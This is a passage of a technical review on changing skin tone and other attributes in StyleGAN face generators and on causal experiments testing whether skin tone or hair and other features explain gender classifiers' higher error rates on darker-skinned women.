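A direction in w changes the style values of all 18 layers, so an edit meant for one attribute can affect the whole image. Researchers have tried to prevent this by applying the edit to fewer layers, or even to a single one of the 9,088 style values. They have also trained networks to compute a separate edit for each face instead of using a fixed direction. Both methods work well for hair, glasses and beards. There is much less evidence for skin tone, mostly because researchers left it out of their measurements.

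### Limiting an edit to some of the layers

In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues found directions without labels. They drew random codes, computed w for each, and applied principal component analysis to the w values. This gives the direction along which w varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A person then moves faces along each direction and names the edits that look useful.

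The directions that account for the most variation often change several attributes at once. In StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the second direction turned the head and also changed apparent gender. Applied to only the first three layers, it still turned the head but affected gender much less. Another direction changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but when applied only from the sixth layer onward, it changed lighting with less effect on the other two.

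Restricting a skin tone edit to the late layers should protect face shape in the same way, though not hair colour or lighting.

The effect of an edit can also depend on the face. The GANSpace wrinkles edit aged adults but did almost nothing to a child's face, and the lipstick edit had little or no effect on men. Moving faces far along the gender direction toward masculine tended to add a microphone to the image. Härkönen and colleagues think such effects come from the training photographs. A skin tone edit that looks clean on one group of faces may therefore work differently on another.

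*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) later found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent, gave better separation.

### Searching the style channels

Wu and colleagues narrowed the edit further by looking for single style channels in StyleGAN2 that control one part of the face or one attribute.

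They first searched for channels that affect a single region. They generated 1,000 faces and used a segmentation network to outline regions such as the hair and mouth. For each channel, they computed which parts of the image would respond most to a small change in its value, and measured how well those parts overlapped with each region. They kept a channel if the same region overlapped most in the majority of images, and did so at least twice as often as any other region.

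Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 passed. About 35% of these controlled clothes, 21% hair, 10% ears, 9% the background and 9% the neck. The rest controlled the mouth, eyebrows, nose or eyes. The list has no region for facial skin. A channel that darkened all of the skin would affect the neck, ears and nose together, but this search was designed to find channels that affect only one region.

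None of the 3,040 channels that convert feature maps to colours had a local effect. When Wu and colleagues changed these channels at random, the image's colours changed but its shapes did not. The channels at middle resolutions typically recoloured the whole face, and those at high resolutions recoloured the whole image. These colour channels are an obvious place to look for a skin tone control that does not change face shape, although they may also recolour the hair.

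The second search started from an attribute. Suppose we want the channel for grey hair and have some pictures of grey-haired people. For each picture and each channel, Wu and colleagues computed how far the channel's value lies from its average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. They then took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences over the example pictures, and ranked the channels by

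θ = |μ| / σ.

A channel ranks high if the example faces differ consistently from the average face on that channel. Its score, θ, is their mean difference from the average face divided by their spread. If grey-haired faces lie 2 standard deviations above average on one channel, with a spread of 0.5, θ is 4. On a channel where they lie 0.5 above average with a spread of 1, θ is 0.5.

This method needs only 10 to 30 example faces for each attribute, all of them with the attribute, while InterFaceGAN used 20,000. In a test on sideburns, smiling and grey hair, 20 examples put a working channel among the top five more than 92% of the time when the search covered only channels active in the relevant region.

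A channel can rank highly for an attribute because it controls a feature that often appears with that attribute, such as hair texture in pictures of dark-skinned people. Boundaries fitted to labels have the same problem. Wu and colleagues therefore changed each of the top 30 channels and looked at the result. Their search excluded the 3,040 colour channels, so it could not have found a skin tone control among them.

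### What the search found about skin

Wu and colleagues started with the 40 attributes that CelebA labels. They dropped nine that were rare in the generator's output, two that were too subjective and three that described a neutral state, such as "no beard". For 16 of the remaining 26, including glasses, smiling, lipstick, gender and grey hair, they found at least one single channel that controlled the attribute. The top-ranked channel worked for 14 of those 16.

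These are the results that bear most closely on skin or on features that people associate with ethnicity:

| Attribute | Result | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | Not tested | Too rare among generated faces |
| Rosy cheeks | Not tested | Too rare among generated faces |
| Heavy make-up | Not tested | Too subjective |
| Big lips | No separate channel | Goes with skin colour in FFHQ |
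| Big nose | No separate channel | Correlated with other visible features |
| High cheekbones | No separate channel | Goes with smiling |
| Black hair, blond hair | Channel found | The same channel ranked first for both |

FFHQ has more light-skinned faces than dark-skinned ones, so if the pale skin label was rare, it presumably marks unusual pallor rather than light skin in general. Even a successful control for it would have shown little about how to change skin tone across its whole range.

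The result for big lips is more informative. Lip size and skin colour vary together in the training photographs, and Wu and colleagues could not find a channel that changed lip size alone. This kind of mixing would make a skin tone edit change face shape as well. The evidence is limited because they checked only 30 channels for each attribute, and they missed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows that they found when searching by region.

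A single channel is unlikely to control apparent ethnicity, which, like age, depends on several visible features. Wu and colleagues found no single channel for "young", but they did find separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which are all associated with age.

In *FairStyle*, Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022) tried to make StyleGAN2 produce more balanced sets of faces. For simple attributes such as glasses, they raised and lowered each channel by 10 in 128 random faces and kept the one that most changed a classifier's score. They considered race more complex and had no ready-made classifier for it, so they used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to find channels that brought faces closer to prompts such as "a black person". These channels may change skin colour, hair, face shape or a mixture, because the prompt does not distinguish between them.

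### Measuring side effects with Attribute Dependency

To compare editing methods, Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency. It uses classifiers for many attributes, each of which gives a face a raw score l, the number that the classifier would convert to a probability. An edit aims to change the score of the target attribute t by a set amount. Attribute Dependency is the average change in the scores of the other attributes:

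mean AD = average over faces of (1/k) Σ |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ),

where the sum runs over the k attributes other than t, Δlᵢ is the change in the score of attribute i, and σ(lᵢ) is the standard deviation of that score over a large set of generated faces. The published formula has no absolute value bars, but without them a rise in one attribute would cancel a fall in another. A lower value means a cleaner edit.

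Averaging can hide a single large side effect. Suppose a lipstick edit shifts the gender score by 0.6 standard deviations and the scores of 29 other non-target attributes by 0.1 each. The mean change across these 30 attributes is only 0.12. Wu and colleagues therefore also report max AD, which uses the largest change for each face and would be 0.6 here.

They warn that the classifiers can score edits incorrectly. In the real photographs used to train a lipstick classifier, most people wearing lipstick are women, so the classifier may give a man with lipstick a score that means "no lipstick". They therefore ignore the sign of a score and use only how much it changes. They also found that scores shift slightly when only fine details of hair and skin texture change, so they measured these shifts with a control group of faces that had the same style values but different random noise inputs.

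The problem remains for skin even when the metric uses changes in the score. If a classifier for big lips associates dark skin with big lips, darkening a face could raise its score even if the lips stayed the same. Attribute Dependency would then record a side effect that did not happen. It could also miss a real change in the lips if the change in skin colour pushed the score the other way.

Wu and colleagues compared single channels with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace on gender, grey hair and lipstick. They set the strength of each edit so that all three methods changed the target score equally, and used the same 3,000 faces for each. Single channels had the lowest mean AD and max AD for all three attributes at every strength tested.

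In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes made the face look like a different person, and its grey hair edit added wrinkles. GANSpace's grey hair edit aged the rest of the face, and its lipstick edit changed how light the face was. Attribute Dependency could not directly measure that change in lightness, because it used only the 31 attributes that were common enough in the generator's output, and pale skin was not one of them.

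They also measured identity change with FaceNet, a face recognition network that turns each face into a list of numbers. The lists for the original and edited faces were closer together with single-channel edits than with the other two methods. Like the Attribute Dependency results, this supports single-channel editing in general but does not show how well it would work for skin tone.

Editing a real photograph adds a trade-off between reproducing it accurately and making edits look natural. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the style values directly to match a photograph, they got the most accurate copies but the least natural edits. Inversion into w had the opposite result. They got a reasonable compromise by training a network to estimate the style values and then adjusting them for only 50 steps. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) still lists this trade-off, along with directions that are not fully independent,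 among the difficulties of editing faces with GANs.

### Training a network to make the edit

InterFaceGAN moves every face in the same direction to change an attribute. Yao, Newson and colleagues (2021), in *A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos*, let the direction depend on the face. Their editor computes

new code = w + α f(w),

where α sets the strength and f is a single linear layer of a neural network. They trained a separate f for each of the 40 CelebA attributes, using codes that they obtained by inverting the 30,000 photographs in CelebA-HQ.

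Training balances three aims. The first is to change the target attribute, as judged by a classifier that works directly on codes. The second is to leave the other attributes alone, since otherwise changing gender could add a beard. The third is to keep the new code close to the old one. Without this aim, the edited face no longer looked like the same person.

The second aim is deliberately relaxed for attributes that correlate with the target in the training photographs. The penalty for changing another attribute is multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the size of that correlation, so an attribute with a correlation of 0.6 gets only 40% of the usual penalty. This makes sense for "chubby" and "double chin", but it also weakens the protection for any feature that correlates with skin tone in CelebA-HQ.

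Yao and colleagues compared their editor with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace on 1,000 FFHQ photographs. All three did well on beard, gender and smile. When editing other attributes, the new editor preserved more of the non-target attributes for the same change in the target, and it preserved identity similarly or better.

Pale skin is one of the 40 attributes. The researchers show pictures of it as a single edit and as the last of five edits to the same face, but they report no separate measurement for it. Their preservation test would also be a weak check on skin tone, because it counts an attribute as changed only when a classifier's probability crosses 0.5. If another edit darkened a face from medium to dark, the classifier would label the face "not pale" both before and after, and the test would miss the change.

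Khodadadeh, Ghadar and colleagues (2022), in *Latent to Latent*, trained one network for 35 attributes. The network, developed mostly at Adobe, takes the code of a face and a list of requested changes and returns a new code in a single step. Training penalizes several kinds of failure:

- The edited face should have the requested attributes and keep its other attributes, according to a network trained on labels from Microsoft's face analysis service.
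- An edit followed by its opposite should return the original code.
- A request for no change should leave the code as it was.
- The new code should stay near the old one, which helps protect things that no attribute describes, such as clothes and background.
- FaceNet should still see the same person.

The example pictures show tone edits in both directions, labelled "Tone+" and "Tone−", but the measured comparisons cover eight other attributes: age, baldness, beard, expression, gender, glasses and two kinds of head rotation. The network preserved identity best, or tied for best, on five of the eight. For beard edits, the distance between the original and edited faces was 0.28, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 for InterFaceGAN, GANSpace and StyleFlow, another trained editor. GANSpace did better on age edits, with a distance of 0.46 against the network's 0.57.

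In a user study, annotators marked unwanted changes in edited faces. In age edits of 20 women, they marked 7 unwanted changes for the new network, 13 for GANSpace, 15 for InterFaceGAN and 21 for StyleFlow. They could mark changes only in identity, gender, hair colour, hair length, facial hair and glasses, so an age edit that lightened the skin would not have counted. The evidence that this network can change skin tone without changing other features is therefore a few pictures, and there is no measurement of how much its other edits change skin tone.

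A trained editor can still change features that the user didn't ask it to change. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) examined a trained StyleGAN2 editor that follows text instructions. When the instruction was to add bangs to a man's face, the editor also made large changes in the layers that control gender, face structure and make-up. Most faces with bangs in the training photographs were women's.

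### Giving an attribute several directions

The editors discussed so far mostly treat an attribute as a matter of degree, which suits skin tone better than race. *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space* (Naveh and Hel-Or, 2022) gives each attribute a set of directions, and trains the sets for different attributes to be perpendicular to each other. It includes race as an attribute, using labels from a race classifier, and has pictures of several different race edits of the same person.

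The system was trained using 2,000 generated faces. The part of one face's code that belonged to an attribute was replaced with the corresponding part from another face, and classifiers were used to check that only this attribute had changed. When several attributes were edited at once in 1,000 faces, the correlation between changes in age and glasses was 0.36, compared with 0.60 for InterFaceGAN. Between age and gender it was 0.39, compared with 0.57.

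The tables omit race because they compare only attributes that all the methods could edit. The identity test also omits it, because Naveh and Hel-Or limited that test to edits that should preserve identity, such as glasses and smiling. As with tone, the evidence that race can be separated from other attributes consists of pictures.

A generator can also have a built-in skin colour control. *Bringing Diversity from Diffusion Models to Semantic-Guided Face Asset Generation* (2025) describes a generator of 3D faces that takes skin colour and ethnicity as separate inputs. Its examples show each person in five skin colours from light to dark, with the same facial features. The colours stay within the range found in the training data for that person's ethnicity, so the examples do not test unusual combinations of skin colour and ethnicity.

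### Changing correlated features on purpose

Skin tone and lip colour should sometimes change together, because a face with a new skin tone and unchanged lips would look less believable. *Geometry-Aware Texture Generation for 3D Head Modeling with Artist-driven Control* (2025) describes a system for 3D heads with a single skin tone control that also adjusts the colour of the lips. In the researchers' comparison, the usual method of shifting the hue, saturation and brightness of the whole skin texture gave the lips an unrealistic greenish colour.

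*UP-FacE* (Strohm, Bâce and Bulling, 2026) applies this idea to face shape. Its editor controls 23 features, such as nose width and mouth openness, none of which involves colour. It measures each feature from points that software locates on the face. Mouth openness, for instance, is the vertical distance between a point on the upper lip and one on the lower lip. The editor therefore needs no hand-labelled attributes, and the user can set a feature to a chosen value instead of moving a slider until the face looks right.

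During training, a penalty discourages changes to the other 22 features. As in Yao and colleagues' editor, the penalty is smaller for features correlated with the one being edited. A correlation of 0.7, for example, leaves 30% of the penalty. Strohm and colleagues measured these correlations across the FFHQ photographs. Most pairs were nearly uncorrelated, but mouth width correlated strongly with nose width, and eye width with eyebrow width.

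They tested what this does by training a version with the full penalty for every feature, and editing five random features in each of 10,000 faces:

| Version | Error in the edited feature | Change in features that should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty for correlated features | 0.529 | 0.234 |
| Full penalty for all features | 0.575 | 0.225 |
| No penalty | 0.549 | 0.267 |
| Smaller penalty, edit applied three times | 0.318 | 0.340 |

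Relaxing the penalty made edits about 8% more accurate and increased unwanted changes by about 4%. Applying the editor three times came much closer to the requested value but changed the other features considerably more.

These linked changes are acceptable to someone retouching a portrait, because they keep the face looking natural. They are a serious drawback for someone testing whether a wide nose affects a face recognition program, because the editor may widen the mouth too. The correlations also describe FFHQ as a whole, so they may partly reflect differences between ethnic groups. If so, editing one feature could also shift others toward what is typical of the same group and change the face's apparent ethnicity. Some of the correlations may not be anatomical at all. Strohm and colleagues suspect that chin length and mouth height are correlated in their data partly because both measurements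 change when the whole face sits lower in the picture.

The same rule would be especially harmful for a skin tone control. Lip size and skin colour are correlated in FFHQ, so an editor that tolerated changes in correlated features would be freer to enlarge the lips as it darkened the skin. The edited face might look natural, but if a program or a person treated it differently from the original, the cause could be the lips as well as the skin.

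## Changing skin tone with hair length and gender matched

Gender classifiers, programs that label a face as male or female, failed most often on darker-skinned women in a well-known test on unedited photographs. Researchers later tried to find out whether skin tone or some other feature was the cause, a question they have studied most closely for these classifiers.

### The failures on darker-skinned women

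Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In two existing collections of face photographs, 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so they assembled a more balanced collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the Fitzpatrick skin type of each face. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

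| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three products had their highest error rate on darker-skinned women, but Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

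In these portraits, skin tone nearly coincides with continent. Only about 19 of the 609 Europeans have darker skin, and all 91 of the lighter-skinned Africans are South African. A difference between the two skin groups could therefore come from anything that separates African from Nordic politicians, including how each parliament takes its photographs. To test the effect of photography, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good and consistent quality. The three classifiers misclassified 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1% of the darker-skinned women there, and none of the lighter-skinned women. The South African group had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but differences in photography between countries clearly do not explain the gap.

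The check does not show which feature of the women's faces caused the classifiers' errors. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that dark skin might not be fully responsible, because it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs.

### Recolouring real photographs

The most direct way to isolate skin tone is to change it in a photograph and run the classifier again. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, did this with 1,204 portraits they collected to approximate PPB. Nearly all of the researchers worked at IBM, and they tested IBM's own classifier. By August 2018 it correctly labelled 98.5% of the light-skinned women and 82.5% of the dark-skinned women, up from 65.3% in the earlier test.

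The researchers separated each pixel's colour into brightness and two numbers for hue. The hue numbers of skin pixels hardly differed between light and dark faces, so they changed only the brightness, using two methods. The first finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and adds a constant to move it to a new value. As the formula is written, the constant applies to the whole picture, so it changes the background too. The second reassigns brightness values so that the skin matches the distribution in a target image, while changing the picture as little as possible. Its results looked more realistic but took far longer to compute, so they made only ten versions of each face with it.

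The classifier gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). When the researchers lightened the skin of the dark-skinned women, the score changed by 0.1 or less for 87% of them with the first method and 77% with the second. Lightening corrected the label of 5 of the 212 women with the first method and 9 with the second. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with one method and two new errors with the other.

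Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type has a minimal effect. That is fair for the group as a whole, but the classifier originally mislabelled only about 35 of the 212 dark-skinned women, so nine corrections amount to roughly a quarter of its errors. The average score change under the more realistic method was also distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.071). Most of the gap remained after lightening, but skin tone may have contributed a little to it.

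They then looked at hair, because most of the women the classifier got wrong had short hair:

| Share of women labelled correctly | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was more common among the dark-skinned women (72%) than the light-skinned women (46%). If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, the classifier would get 0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% = 84% of them right, instead of the 80% implied by their actual hair lengths. The figure for light-skinned women is 95%, so hair length explains about 4 points of the 15-point gap in accuracy. This estimate is rough, because the overall accuracies in the paper are about three points higher than the table implies.

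In a second experiment, hair also did not fully explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits to remove all visible hair and trained new classifiers on cropped faces. The gap was still between 14 and 20 points, depending on the classifier.

The researchers suggested that face structure and make-up might explain the remaining errors. They used a method that finds the smallest part of a picture that is enough to produce the same label. For women, it picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with reddened lips. Lips and cheekbones differ on average between women of European and African descent, and a classifier trained on celebrities may associate women with make-up. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not look inside IBM's product and used a simpler classifier of their own. The method also identifies features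 that are enough for the label "female", but not which features led to the errors.

### Using attribute directions to test a classifier

Muthukumar and colleagues did not repeat the recolouring experiment with hairstyles, because nobody had a convincing way to change someone's hair in a photograph without changing anything else. They considered GANs but rejected them, partly because the GANs of the time could not change one attribute in isolation.

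A year later, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues at Google tried it with a smile classifier in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019). They trained a GAN on CelebA and a second network to estimate a photograph's latent code. For each attribute, they fitted a linear boundary between the codes of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, which gave a direction for changing that attribute. The two groups had the same proportions of smiling faces and of men, to keep those features out of the direction. The researchers then moved random codes along each direction and recorded how often the classifier's prediction changed between "smiling" and "not smiling".

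When Denton and colleagues edited age, make-up or stubble, the classifier's prediction changed for some faces even though the mouth looked nearly the same. However, the direction for heavy make-up sometimes also added or removed a beard and altered the hair. Denton and colleagues point out that the classifier may therefore be responding to the make-up or to something else that changed in the picture. They proposed asking people which differences they saw between the two versions, but left that for later work.

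### Building matched grids of faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They accepted that a generator would also change features they had not meant to change, so they had people rate every edited face to measure and allow for these side effects.

The researchers started with 5,000 random faces generated by StyleGAN2, trained on FFHQ. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each face for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake the image looked, with five people rating each attribute of each face. The skin colour scale had six steps, modelled on the Fitzpatrick types. The researchers used human ratings instead of a classifier, which Shen and colleagues had used, because a classifier's biases would have carried over to the directions.

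Next they fitted a linear model for each attribute, which predicts its rating from the intermediate code w:

predicted rating = n·w + b.

They used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, for skin colour, hair length, age and gender. The regression included faces in the middle of the range, which Shen and colleagues had left out. For facial hair, make-up and smiling, they sorted the faces into two groups and fitted an SVM. The direction for each attribute is the fitted vector n.

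The researchers used projection to try to make each direction perpendicular to the vector n of every other attribute. The pseudocode in the supplement to *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* only makes the corrected directions perpendicular to one another. With two attributes, it corrects only the second direction, so moving along the first still changes the second attribute. If the researchers' own program worked the same way, how well each attribute was protected from unintended changes depended on its place in the list.

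Balakrishnan and colleagues built grids of matched faces, which they call transects. For each grid, they drew a random code and moved it to the point where the predicted skin colour, hair length and gender were all at their boundary values. From there they stepped both ways along each of the three corrected directions, in every combination. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of one face, which vary in skin tone (light or dark), hair length (short or medium) and gender (male or female). Every light-skinned, short-haired woman therefore has a dark-skinned counterpart made from the same starting code.

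All 1,000 grids used the same step sizes, chosen by trial and error. The steps ranged from −1.5 to 1.7 for skin colour and from −1.75 to 1.75 for gender. The hair length steps were much smaller, from −0.5 to 0, so the grids contain few women with very long hair.

Then the workers rated all 8,000 new images on the same eight scales. With the original 5,000 faces, that makes 13,000 images × 8 scales × 5 raters = 520,000 ratings. Collecting them took about ten hours and cost a little over $6,000, at 1.2 cents per rating. For most attributes, the typical spread between raters was about a tenth of the scale, less than the distance between neighbouring steps.

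The ratings replaced the intended values, so if the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the face counted as a man.

Not every image was usable:

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| 1,000 grids of eight faces | 8,000 |
| After removing faces that looked fake or fell between categories for skin colour, gender or hair length | 5,713 |
| After also removing children and teenagers, since PPB has only adults | 5,335 |

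This pruning weakened the matching. At most 666 of the 1,000 grids can still have all eight faces, and many light-skinned faces may have lost their dark-skinned counterparts. The later analysis compares groups of faces rather than pairs, so it relies on the groups still being similar on average.

The grids were better balanced than collections of photographs on the attributes that people rated. In FFHQ, CelebA-HQ and PPB, hair length correlates with skin colour even among people of the same gender, but this correlation was largely absent from the grids. Beards and make-up still correlated with gender.

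### How cleanly skin tone changed

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared rows of faces made with and without projection. Without projection, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Projection removed this side effect. It changed the results for skin colour only slightly, and they inferred that the skin direction was already nearly perpendicular to the directions for the other attributes.

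This is the most encouraging result so far for changing skin tone alone, but it is based on example images. The paper does not report the angles between the directions. If the pseudocode was run as printed, edits to an attribute near the top of the list would look much the same with and without projection, whatever the angle between its direction and the others.

The comparison also covers only the attributes that people rated, which did not include nose shape, lip size, lighting or apparent ethnicity. Wu and colleagues found that lip size correlates with skin colour in FFHQ, so a direction that darkens the skin could also thicken the lips, even if it is perpendicular to hair length, age, gender and every other direction in the experiment.

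Even a rated attribute could change by accident, as glasses did in Shen and colleagues' age edits. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard, although they had modelled facial hair too. They suspect this came from the training photographs, in which long-haired men tend to have beards, or from a flaw in the method.

The generator also tended to add earrings when the researchers changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. One man who already had an earring got a larger one in the female version. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings, and earrings were not among the eight scales, so their analysis could account for beards but not earrings.

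### Which features affected the errors

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers to test, both with a common design (ResNet-50), one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset built to balance race, gender and age. They avoided commercial products because companies can change them without notice. On their own copy of PPB, both classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial ones had.

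On the grids, by contrast, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on errors among faces with the same gender and hair length. Both classifiers still made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on women with longer hair. This comparison was not possible with PPB, which has very few long-haired men and few light-skinned women with short hair. But what counts as short is a matter of judgement; Muthukumar and colleagues had counted 46% of the light-skinned women in nearly the same portraits as short-haired.

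Long hair did not change the error rate on men, which is surprising for a classifier that associates long hair with women. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the added beards are a likely reason, since a beard is evidence that a face is male and could cancel the effect of the hair.

They used a regression to estimate the effect of each attribute with the others held constant. In its simplest form it is

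error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + random variation,

where each x is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 if not. The coefficient β for a feature estimates how much that feature adds to the error. Because an error rate must stay between 0 and 1, they used the logistic version, in which the coefficients add to the logarithm of the odds of an error. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, which would turn an error rate of 10% into one of 23%.

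The regression had 17 such features. Facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and make-up. Age also had a significant effect. The coefficients for dark and light skin were the smallest, below even those for facial expression. This held for both classifiers.

The importance of hair length fits other evidence. In Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, Alice Xiang reports that newer models that combine images and text often link long hair with "she" and short hair with "he".

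### When the regression can be trusted

Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions under which a coefficient measures a causal effect. The effects must be roughly linear, the regression must include every relevant attribute, and it must leave out any attribute that the one under study influences. They add that an experimenter can never be sure that these conditions hold.

The regression's linear form means that each feature adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the other features are. The researchers knew that this was not quite true. Their CelebA classifier often misclassified baby boys as girls, so the effect of gender depended on age, which is one reason they dropped children from the analysis. The same problem could arise for skin. Buolamwini and Gebru had found high error rates for darker-skinned women, and a regression with the same skin coefficient for men and women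 cannot represent an effect that exists only for women. If dark skin raised errors on women and lowered them on men, the coefficient could be close to zero. The group comparisons partly address this problem because they were made separately for women and men, and they showed no consistent effect of skin tone in either.

An attribute that nobody rated can distort the results more than a rated one. It is a hidden confounder if it varies with the feature under study and also affects the outcome. In the grids, the main risk comes from features that the edit itself changes. The light-skinned and dark-skinned faces come from the same starting codes, so features that the edit leaves alone should be about equally common in both groups, which is an advantage over photographs.

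Earrings can illustrate what goes wrong. The numbers here are invented. Suppose dark skin raises a classifier's error rate on women by 4 percentage points, and wearing earrings lowers it by 10. Suppose also that the generator puts earrings on 60% of the dark-skinned women and 20% of the light-skinned ones, and that light-skinned women without earrings have an error rate of 20%. Then the average error rates are

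- light-skinned women: 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 18%,
- dark-skinned women: 24 − 0.6 × 10 = 18%.

The experiment would show no effect of skin tone even though there is one. In general, the measured difference is the true effect plus the confounder's effect multiplied by the difference in how often the confounder occurs, here 4 + (−10) × 0.4 = 0. A confounder can also exaggerate the effect. If darkening the skin also dimmed the lighting, and the classifier did poorly in dim light, skin tone would look more important than it is.

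Once people have rated the faces for earrings, the regression can compare faces with earrings only to each other, which removes the distortion. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider this a strength of their approach because researchers who discover a new side effect can collect ratings for it and correct both the analysis and the directions. This works only for side effects that somebody notices, and subtle image flaws that people can't see can also change a classifier's output.

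The third condition can also fail if the regression controls for too much. Suppose darker skin makes lipstick and eye shadow harder to see, so that raters record less make-up and the classifier loses a cue for recognising women. Skin tone would then cause errors by making make-up less visible. A regression that holds the make-up rating constant would attribute those errors to make-up and show little or no effect of skin tone. The published results don't show whether this happened, but the regression did include make-up, which affected errors.

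Using raters' judgments as the correct gender labels creates a further problem that regression cannot fix. A synthetic face has no gender apart from how people see it, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could rely partly on names and titles to label the faces in PPB. If darkening a woman's face made both the raters and the classifier more likely to see a man, the two would agree, and the experiment would count the classifier's answer as correct.

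### Why a small effect does not close the gap

Even if all the conditions hold and skin tone has a negligible effect on these two classifiers, they would still mislabel darker-skinned women more often. The experiment is meant to measure the effect of changing only a woman's skin tone, whereas the error rates in *Gender Shades* also reflect the hair, faces and make-up of actual darker-skinned women.

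A classifier can ignore skin tone and still make more errors on dark-skinned women. Suppose it mislabels 25% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. With the hair lengths that Muthukumar and colleagues counted, it would mislabel 0.72 × 25 + 0.28 × 5 = 19% of the dark-skinned women and 0.46 × 25 + 0.54 × 5 = 14% of the light-skinned ones. Changing only the skin tone in their photos would not change any of these results.

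*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) concludes from the recolouring experiment that the unequal accuracy is probably not due to skin type. This is a reasonable conclusion about the cause, but it does not mean that the classifiers treat the groups equally well.

The distinction matters most for deciding how to repair a classifier. An engineer relying on the PPB results might add more photographs of dark-skinned women to the training set. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue, based on their own results, for adding more long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, and more children and teenagers. Muthukumar and colleagues, with similar evidence about skin colour, had recommended training photographs that vary in ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status, because they suspected that face structure caused the errors.

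The grids cannot settle this disagreement because they did not deliberately vary face structure. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that the generator tends to produce Caucasian-looking faces. Although they steered it towards a wider range, a dark-skinned woman in a grid may be a typical FFHQ face with darker skin. If so, the experiment shows that the classifiers work on such a face, but it provides little evidence about how well they would work on a woman from Senegal or Rwanda. The cropped portraits suggest that they might not work well, because the gap there remained after all hair was removed. An engineer who followed only the advice about hair length might therefore leave a good part of the problem unfixed.

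Some current gender classifiers still do worst on Black women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on two sets of faces, each generated by a different version of Stable Diffusion. InsightFace recognised 39.5% of the Black women as women in one set and 58.5% in the other, and DeepFace recognised 32.5% and 58.5%, the lowest figures for any group. The FairFace classifier got at least 95.5% right for women of every racial category. Its balanced training photographs may have helped, but a classifier that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained on FairFace still did worst on the dark-skinned women in PPB. The racial categories in the 2026 test differ in many features at once, so the test can't identify which features cause the errors.

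The causal question is still open. The finding that skin tone hardly matters comes from two research classifiers, one generator and a scale that runs only from light to dark. A later experiment changed the lightness and hue of skin separately and found that skin tone does shift gender predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues also warned that extending their method to face recognition would not be straightforward, though they took this up in later work.

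## Separating skin lightness from skin hue

Thong and colleagues, at Sony AI and the University of Tokyo, ran that later experiment. They object to scales that run only from light to dark, because skin colour also varies between red and yellow. With age, for example, Asian skin tends to become darker and yellower and Caucasian skin darker and redder, but a light-to-dark scale shows the same change for both. So they measured lightness and hue separately and looked for a latent direction for each.

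### Skin colour in numbers

Image files usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Thong and colleagues convert it to CIELAB, a standard from 1976 that follows human colour perception more closely. It also uses three numbers:

- L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white).
- a* is negative for green and positive for red.
- b* is negative for blue and positive for yellow.

Skin has positive a* and b*. The hue angle,

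h* = arctan(b*/a*),

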